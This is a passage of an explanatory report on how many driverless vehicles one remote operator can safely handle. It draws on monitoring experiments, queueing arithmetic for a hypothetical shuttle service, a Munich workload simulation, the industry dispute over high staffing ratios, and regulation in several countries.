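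How often takeovers overlap depends on how often vehicles need a remote driver. If each of the 15 vehicles needs a three-minute takeover every ten hours, at random, two or more takeovers overlap about 0.3 per cent of the time. If each needs one every hour, they overlap 17 per cent of the time, and the company would need somebody on standby. Even a single takeover leaves two colleagues with more vehicles to watch, including some they have not been following.

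A company can avoid much of this reshuffling by separating the jobs. In a structure Andreas Schrank and Carmen Kettwich proposed in 2021, summarised by Colley and colleagues, a coordinator keeps an overview of all incidents, some operators drive individual vehicles, and others manage the fleet. The monitor then never has to look away to drive. But every vehicle that needs driving passes to someone who has not seen what led to the problem, so the monitor should explain it during the handover.

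### Long sessions made of short trials

None of these experiments shows how trained operators perform over a full shift. Kalamkar and colleagues' first experiment took two hours per person, but no monitoring period lasted longer than 15 minutes. Colley and colleagues' sessions averaged 80 minutes, but participants spent at most 24 minutes guiding cars. The Coventry participants monitored vehicles for an hour in total, split across four trials with different fleets. Breaks and changes of task help people stay alert, so these results probably describe operators near their best.

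Research published in 2026 has the same gap. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), 18 postgraduate students and research staff at Cranfield University monitored one simulated car or drone at a time. Each session lasted one and a half to two hours and consisted of 18 short trials. The vehicle drove or flew itself for about ten seconds before up to three others converged on it, so participants never waited long for something to happen.

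The experiment is still useful for display design. Participants who wore a vest that vibrated on the side of the approaching hazard rated their situation awareness higher than when they had only screens, and they did not report more workload. An operator watching one vehicle might therefore be able to learn about another through touch. But self-ratings of awareness can rise with confidence even if people notice no more than before, and participants did not have to tell several vehicles apart by touch.

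Participants in Coventry found too many messages distracting, and the university suggests using sound or voice alerts instead. Touch and sound alerts would both lose their value if every vehicle used them for routine updates.

Training could raise or lower the limits. A practised operator should recognise a familiar scene faster and switch between vehicles with less effort. But someone who has seen a thousand harmless stops may check the next one less carefully than a volunteer on their first day. Feng lists the safe number of vehicles and the length of a shift among the open questions.

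### Five in the laboratory and forty in service

The optimum of about five vehicles and the commercial ratio of about 40 to 1 come from different jobs. The Coventry participants had to watch every vehicle and find the stuck ones. Waymo had about 43 vehicles per agent on duty in February 2026, and its agents did not watch a car until it sent a request.

| Setting | Vehicles | Who first identifies a problem | What the person does |
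|---|---|---|---|
| Shoffner and Feng | 1–2 | The person | Detects failures |
| Kalamkar and colleagues | 4 | The person | Reports alerts, sometimes while driving |
| Coventry | 3–9 | The person, helped by vehicle messages | Passes stuck vehicles to a colleague |
| Colley and colleagues | 1–4, all asking at once | The vehicle | Guides each one past roadworks |
| Waymo, February 2026 | About 43 per agent on duty | The vehicle | Answers one request at a time |

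How often vehicles need help can also vary widely. At Coventry's rate of one situation per vehicle every ten minutes, 40 vehicles would produce one every 15 seconds, too many for one person to handle. If each vehicle instead needed help every two hours, five vehicles would produce a request only every 24 minutes, and many of Coventry's 15-minute trials would have passed without one. The best fleet size for vehicles that rarely need help could be well above five, or monitoring them could be too dull for anyone to do well.

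Colley and colleagues' limit of two or three simultaneous requests is also compatible with a ratio of 40 vehicles to one operator. If each vehicle needed a minute of help every two hours on average, four or more would be waiting for or receiving help only about 1 per cent of the time. If requests doubled, this share would rise to 20 per cent, and the operator would often face the conditions that Colley and colleagues' participants found hardest.

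One person can supervise many more robots when the robots work as a group. Mobility Engineering's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) reports research involving Oregon State University in which one person supervised more than 100 ground and aerial robots without an undue workload. A single instruction can direct many robots in a swarm towards a shared goal. But robotaxis carry different passengers to different places, so an operator usually has to understand each vehicle's situation separately.

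Chen and colleagues expect continuous monitoring to become infeasible as robotaxi fleets grow, and argue that queues of requests can scale to any size. A queue can keep up with requests if the company hires enough operators, but this does not guarantee that each operator understands the scene before answering.

Bogg, Birrell and colleagues (2026) raise a similar concern in *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?*, a review of research on remote operation. They note that some commercial models have one person supervising over 30 vehicles, and see a widening gap between what companies want and what may be appropriate for operators. Their warning applies most clearly to operators who have to watch 30 vehicles. An agent who answers one request at a time avoids that burden but still has to switch repeatedly between unfamiliar scenes.

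Waiting for requests also means that nobody is watching for problems that a vehicle fails to detect, such as the parked bicycle that the cart at Eiheiji did not recognise. A person monitoring five vehicles has some chance of catching such a failure, but it may be modest, since the Coventry participants mostly followed the vehicles' signals about whether help was needed.

The laboratory results do not establish how many vehicles trained staff can safely handle on real shifts, and a commercial ratio shows only how many people a company chose to put on duty. Neither shows how often operators give wrong answers as their workload rises. Waymo already measures its agents' correctness and handling time. If it published separate error rates for quiet and busy hours, outsiders could see whether agents make more mistakes when requests follow one another without a pause.

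## Setting route, stopping behaviour and staffing together

A company can't sensibly choose a vehicles-per-operator ratio until it knows where the vehicles will drive and what they will do when they get stuck. Kitazaki's 2021 diagram connected these choices but did not show how strongly one affects another. Simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of these effects for a small service, and a German research team has modelled a similar problem in more detail.

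### One shuttle service, three changes

A hypothetical town runs six driverless shuttles at 12 km/h on a path closed to cars. One remote operator answers requests for help from all six. Each shuttle requests help once every two hours of driving on average, and stops by itself before doing so. The operator takes a minute to resolve each problem.

The table shows the effect of three successive changes to the service. The request rates and handling times are assumptions. The calculation ignores passenger stops but accounts for a stuck shuttle sending no further requests, which matters in a small fleet.

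| Service | Shuttles | Each shuttle requests help | Handling time | Operator busy | Average wait | Time each shuttle is stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path only, 12 km/h | 6 | Every 2 hours | 1 min | 5% | 3 s | 1% |
| Half the route on streets | 6 | Every 30 min | 2 min | 37% | 48 s | 9% |
| 24 km/h, same timetable | 3 | Every 15 min | 2 min | 34% | 31 s | 14% |
| Fleet doubled | 6 | Every 15 min | 2 min | 64% | 108 s | 20% |

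The ratio is six to one in the first, second and last rows, yet the average wait rises from 3 seconds to nearly two minutes.

Extending the route into mixed traffic mainly gives the operator more to interpret, such as whether a van is about to pull out or whom a driver is waving at, so requests come more often and take longer. In *Remote operation of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Kalaiyarasan, Simpson and colleagues (2021) rated a similar pair of cases for the British transport research company TRL. They gave a green risk rating to remote assistance for delivery vehicles on pavements and cycle lanes, and an amber one to helping a vehicle round an obstruction on a public road. These were initial ratings, before any safety measures, and drew on a literature review and 17 interviews.

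A stopped shuttle is also more of a problem on the street, where it may block a lane for almost three minutes per request, than on the path, where people can walk round it. A second operator would cut the average wait from 48 seconds to about 2, but each shuttle would still be stuck 6 per cent of the time, because resolving a problem takes two minutes. Halving the number of requests would reduce that share to 4 per cent with only one operator. The town might do this by using traffic signals that send the shuttles a message when they may cross, and by marking roadworks on the map before the first departure.

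Doubling the speed lets the town keep its timetable with three shuttles instead of six. Each shuttle covers twice the distance in an hour, so if the number of problems per kilometre stays the same, it has problems twice as often. The operator then has about as much work as before, although the ratio of shuttles to operators has halved. Problems per kilometre might fall, though, because fewer drivers would try to overtake a shuttle doing 24 km/h.

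Higher speed mainly adds time pressure, and only if the shuttles request help while moving. With a hazard 100 metres ahead, the time the operator has to answer while leaving the shuttle room to stop gently falls from 29 seconds to 13. Nearly a quarter of requests would arrive while the operator was helping another shuttle, and those would wait over two minutes on average. With one operator, the shuttles therefore have to stop before handover, because requesting help while moving would require someone who was always free.

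Even a shuttle that always stops first needs about 11 metres for a gentle stop at the higher speed, instead of 3. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) links the vehicle's ability to bring itself to a safe stop with where remote operation is acceptable. On that principle, the town could allow 24 km/h only on stretches where a shuttle can detect obstacles far enough ahead and has somewhere safe to stop.

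Doubling the fleet makes requests overlap. With six fast shuttles, each is stuck a fifth of the time, so the town pays for six but has fewer than five moving on average. The operator also has to switch between scenes more often. A second operator who shares the queue would cut the average wait from 108 seconds to 8. Software could help decide which shuttle to deal with first. *FleetAgent* (2026) proposes a system that uses compact data messages from the vehicles to identify which ones are likely to need attention and explain their situation. Such a system could put a shuttle blocking a junction ahead of one in a lay-by, but the operator would still have the same number of problems to solve.

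### Human error in a chain of failures

In *The work organization in teleoperated driving*, Grabbe, Brettschneider and Bengler (2024) of the Technical University of Munich asked how many vehicles one operator can monitor and help. They began with human-reliability analysis, which estimates how often people fail at a task and combines those failures with equipment failures.

The error probabilities for choosing between manoeuvres or paths are general figures from an established handbook. They range from 1 in 100 to 3 in 10, which is wide enough to support almost any staffing level.

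They then calculated the mean time between failures, the average time a system runs before something goes wrong. Suppose a vehicle needs help every 20 minutes, each problem takes 5 minutes to fix, and the operator makes an error every 60 minutes. If the service needs both the vehicle and the operator to work, the combined time between failures is:

1 / (1/20 + 1/60 + 5/(20 × 60)) ≈ 14 minutes

The vehicle and operator together fail more often than the vehicle alone. An operator who responds only after a vehicle has stopped can shorten the stoppage but can't prevent it, and sometimes adds an error. To reduce stoppages, the operator would have to watch the vehicle and step in before it stops. The three inputs are illustrative, and the formula counts a harmless stop and a dangerous wrong answer equally, so it is a poor measure of safety.

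Grabbe and colleagues conclude that help on request suits small ODDs and reliable vehicles, while large ODDs or unreliable vehicles call for permanent monitoring. The route would therefore determine whether operators have to watch continuously, which limits how many vehicles they can cover. The rule is unclear for a robotaxi company that claims high reliability across a whole city, though Waymo has chosen help on request.

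### How small variations spread

For the second part of their study, the Munich researchers used the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), which Erik Hollnagel developed to describe how people and technology do everyday work. An analyst proceeds in four steps:

1. Divide the work into functions, such as driving, monitoring or assisting remotely. For each one, record its input, output, preconditions, resources, controls and timing.
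2. Describe how each function's output normally varies, for example by coming late or being imprecise.
3. Trace how that variation affects the functions that depend on the output.
4. Look for ways to monitor and limit the variations that could combine badly.

The method is useful because an accident can develop without any single part failing. Suppose rain slightly blurs a shuttle's video and the operator takes half a minute longer to understand it. A second shuttle then waits longer at a junction and impatient drivers squeeze past it, which makes the operator's next scene harder to interpret. Each variation is ordinary, but together they can have serious consequences. Hollnagel calls this functional resonance.

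Grabbe and colleagues reviewed 77 sources and interviewed seven experts, five from research and two from industry, to build a general map of remote operation. The functions with the most connections included driving the vehicle, providing the remote link, monitoring and operating remotely. Functions with many connections are a good place to look for problems, but the number of connections doesn't measure how likely problems are.

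### Eighteen ways to staff a shuttle service

The researchers then built a simpler, numerical model. It simulates one, five or ten shuttles, each driving 20 km of city streets, which takes an hour if nothing goes wrong. Ten was the upper limit because two companies, Ottopia and Einride, had assumed that one person could cover ten vehicles.

Each shuttle needed help three, six or nine times an hour. Two-thirds of these events required remote assistance, a sixth required remote driving, and in the other sixth someone watching stepped in early. Either one operator did everything, or a dispatcher monitored the shuttles and passed requests to the operator.

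The operator's workload started at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. It rose by 5 points each time the operator gave assistance, 15 each time they drove remotely and 3 each time they stepped in early. It fell by 2 points for each minute without a request, or by 4 if there was a dispatcher. Grabbe and colleagues considered a score between 30 and 70 manageable, and treated lower scores as boredom and higher scores as overload.

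The researchers excluded two of the 18 combinations, in which requests would have come every minute, and ran each of the remaining 16 combinations 1,000 times. Only three of these kept the average workload in the manageable range for an hour.

| Shuttles per operator | Events per shuttle per hour | Separate dispatcher | Events per hour in total | Shuttles per person, counting the dispatcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
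| 5 | 3 | No | 15 | 5 |
| 5 | 6 | Yes | 30 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 3 | Yes | 30 | 5 |

The second and third rows have the same total, so halving the rate at which shuttles need help allowed twice as many shuttles. The last column assumes that the dispatcher serves only this group. On that assumption, even the ten-to-one arrangement has only five shuttles per person. Five was also the maximum recommended for monitoring after the Coventry experiment, but the Munich result depends on estimated inputs and adds little independent support. Even in these three cases, workload sometimes fell outside the manageable range in individual runs.

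Operators with a single shuttle were bored at every request rate. Grabbe and colleagues suggest giving them other tasks, because the service ran better with one operator per shuttle. The three manageable arrangements scored well in the first hour, but their scores for punctuality, passenger satisfaction and safety had fallen to critical levels by the time the last shuttle arrived.

The model's timings help to explain this. An assisted shuttle stands for at least two minutes and a remotely driven one for at least three, including a minute to stop. Ten shuttles produce 20 requests for assistance and 5 for remote driving each hour, which adds up to 55 minutes if the operator handles them one after another. A queue is then almost inevitable, even though the workload score looks healthy.

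Some of the poor results may come from an unrealistic queue. The model always serves lower-numbered shuttles first, so shuttle ten waits for all the others, and the punctuality score depends on when the last shuttle arrives. A real control room could use a fairer rule and let operators share requests across a larger fleet, which the model excludes.

Other assumptions are too generous. The simulated operators never make mistakes, the network never fails, no passenger falls ill and the vehicles otherwise drive without error. The researchers also assumed the benefit of a dispatcher, by specifying that the operator's workload falls twice as fast when someone else monitors. Kalamkar and colleagues' experiment is better evidence for separating the jobs. In it, the share of missed alerts rose by about 27 percentage points when people had to drive as well as monitor.

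The request rates came from the experts' estimates, so the model can't establish that ten vehicles are safe or that eleven are too many. It does show why a staffing ratio needs to be stated with a request rate. Grabbe and colleagues recommend aiming for at most three requests per shuttle per hour, the lowest rate in the model.

### Dividing the work in the control room

The town with six fast shuttles could have a second employee either answer requests or monitor the shuttles. Sharing the requests would cut the average wait from 108 seconds to 8, but nobody would be watching for problems that the shuttles fail to detect. A dedicated monitor would leave the wait unchanged but might notice a shuttle about to clip a parked bicycle. On the original path, where a single operator was busy only 5 per cent of the time, sharing requests would barely shorten the wait, so the second person would be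 more useful as a monitor.

Specialist teams depend even more on the size of the service. Waymo can keep a separate team for crashes and dealings with the police because its thousands of cars give that team regular work. A town with six shuttles might go years without a serious collision, so its specialists would have little practice. The town could share a team with other towns, or train its operators to secure the scene and pass the case on. Tesla still relies on local staff for some of its cars, which need a chase vehicle or a person to oversee the driving, according to The News' *Waymo and Tesla cars rely on remote human operators, not just AI*.

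Grabbe and colleagues also propose a standby operator who helps at busy times. The normal ratio could be ten vehicles to one operator, with a temporary switch to one to one in an emergency. The normal ratio is therefore safe only if the company can bring in the extra operator quickly.

Bad weather tests this because it affects many vehicles at once. If heavy rain doubled the request rate of the six fast shuttles, the average wait for one operator would rise from 108 seconds to almost four minutes. Calling in a standby operator would cut the wait to about half a minute and keep the whole fleet running. Taking three shuttles out of service would cut it to one minute without extra staff, but the town would have to withdraw them before the rain gets heavy, because a stuck shuttle can't drive itself to the depot.

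*Risk Assessment for Remote Operation of Level 4 Automated Driving Systems* (Ma, Correa Jullian and colleagues, 2024) clarifies who should make that decision. In its model of a generic fleet, the ADS developer sets limits, for example on area or speed, and the fleet operator enforces them and adds stricter ones where passenger safety requires it. The fleet operator is also responsible for training, working conditions and dispatching. A manager on duty could therefore reduce the speed or close the street section on a wet day without waiting for the developer. The assessment identifies 20 hazard scenarios involving human error, system failure or unsafe interactions, but it is qualitative and doesn't show how often each hazard occurs.

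### The dispute over scaling

Raising the ratio lowers the cost of each trip, and the industry needs that saving. Elektroniktidningen reported in 2026 that no robotaxi business had yet made a profit and that WeRide had lost 231 million dollars the year before.

In *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?*, Bogg, Birrell and colleagues argue that much research and many commercial plans optimistically assume that remote operators can easily replace onboard safety staff. They consider the remote task fundamentally different because network delay and divided attention make it harder for operators to understand the scene and intervene in time. They question plans to assign more than 30 vehicles to each operator and argue that the industry should limit or avoid some remote roles, even where the technology works.

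Companies reply that this misdescribes the job. *When Stopping Fails* reports that they have told lawmakers their remote staff only advise the vehicle when it requests help and do not "control, steer, or drive". In *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman summarises the industry's reasoning that if the operator has no steering wheel, the computer must be driving and is therefore responsible for safety. On this view, 40 cars per person is no more alarming than a telephone helpline with thousands of customers, provided callers can wait safely.

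The reply has some merit, because experiments on monitoring can't establish a staffing limit for operators who only answer requests. But it holds only if the vehicle requests help when it needs to and rejects bad advice.

Koopman disputes the first condition, because the computer has to recognise when to call for help. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), by the German parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, describes a Level 4 system as one that recognises all its own limits. The cart that hit a bicycle at Eiheiji and the Waymo cars that drove into motorway roadworks did not recognise theirs. Lowering the ratio of cars to agents by hiring more people to wait for requests would not have helped in those cases, which instead support monitoring or better software.

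The second condition failed in Austin, where the car acted on a wrong answer about a school bus. One case isn't enough to tell how often this happens, but a company could find out by mixing recorded scenes with known answers into its agents' ordinary work. It could then replay the wrong answers in simulation to see whether the ADS would have followed them. The companies' case for high ratios would be much stronger if errors stayed rare in busy hours and the ADS stopped most of the dangerous ones. If errors increase with workload and the ADS acts on them, Bogg and colleagues' warning also applies to people who only answer requests.

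A large company could collect the data quickly. Suppose agents give one dangerous answer per 10,000 requests in quiet hours and two in busy hours. With 200,000 requests from each period, they would give about 20 dangerous answers in quiet hours and 40 in busy hours, a gap that chance would rarely produce. If each ride produced one request, Waymo would have enough data within a week. A laboratory study with two dozen participants could not detect such a difference.

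Requests that a vehicle should have sent but did not are harder to count. A company could have reviewers watch random samples of driving without requests and mark when the vehicle needed help. This would quantify Koopman's concern.

Outsiders lack even basic figures. *Why every robotaxi needs a backseat driver*, published by Future Transport News, reports that Siddartha Khastgir of the University of Warwick said at a 2025 conference that people believed Waymo had about one operator per car. Waymo's figures for February 2026 imply 43 cars per agent on duty. Different ways of counting could explain part of that gap, but probably not all of it.

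### Legal requirements on stopping and staffing

China provides the clearest example of a numerical limit. In its December 2023 trial guidelines, the transport ministry called for at least one remote safety officer for every three fully driverless taxis. Pony.ai later reported 20 vehicles per operator and WeRide 40, so either authorities have since allowed higher ratios or the companies count differently. Huang (2026) reported in *US eyes looser robotaxi rules as China sets national standard* that a mandatory national safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles was going through approval in July 2026.

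In Japan, the 2023 approval of the Eiheiji carts depended on their ability to stop safely by themselves, and a separate permit covered the service on its route. The staffing there, one person for up to three carts, doesn't establish a national limit.

British policy has concentrated on licensing the organisations involved. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets ministers set up a licensing scheme for companies that run vehicles with nobody in charge on board. The Law Commission's *Remote driving* discusses short-term changes to existing vehicle rules and a longer-term licensing system. In research for TRL, Kalaiyarasan and colleagues recommended that remote assistance should never be so urgent that it requires an instant response. The vehicle would then have to keep itself safe until a response arrives. This recommendation is not a legal requirement.

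US authorities have mostly acted on equipment, routes and emergencies. Huang reports that federal regulators were considering dropping the steering wheel requirement for fully driverless vehicles. California restricted routes by banning Waymo's driverless cars from motorways. Texas has moved towards licensing, emergency response plans and closer oversight after robotaxis blocked emergency crews, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). An emergency plan can force a company to keep enough staff to answer the police, even without a set staffing ratio.

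The UN regulation on automated driving covers remote operation but, according to Future Transport News, does not prescribe particular practices, so it leaves more to the safety case.

Germany comes closest to considering route, stopping and staffing together. In 2021 a committee of the Bundestag, the German parliament, recommended legally defining the minimal risk condition as one in which the vehicle comes to a standstill at the safest possible place, either by itself or when the remote technical supervisor prompts it. Vehicles may drive without a driver only in areas that the authorities have approved.

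The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), an ordinance last amended in May 2026, sets out the approval procedure. The applicant must show that someone can deactivate the automated driving function and approve manoeuvres at any time throughout the area, and must declare that it meets the staffing requirements. The authority approves the area only if the vehicle can handle the driving there by itself and the staffing is in place. These approval provisions set no number of vehicles per supervisor, but a long queue of stopped vehicles could cast doubt on whether manoeuvres can be approved at any time.

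German rules also require a vehicle in a minimal risk condition to leave the road without delay. The industry association Bitkom, in *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), asks for this requirement to be interpreted practically, in line with the rules for conventional vehicles. If nobody can restart the vehicle remotely, somebody has to fetch it, so a company needs staff near the route as well as in the control room.

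If the hypothetical town were in Germany, it would need approval for the new street section before any shuttle drove there. The application must also describe the operating conditions, so doubling the speed would probably need the authority's agreement too. A single area approval can cover several vehicles of identical construction, provided each has its own operating permit. The town could then add three shuttles to the same route without changing how they drive, and the legal question would be whether it still had enough staff.
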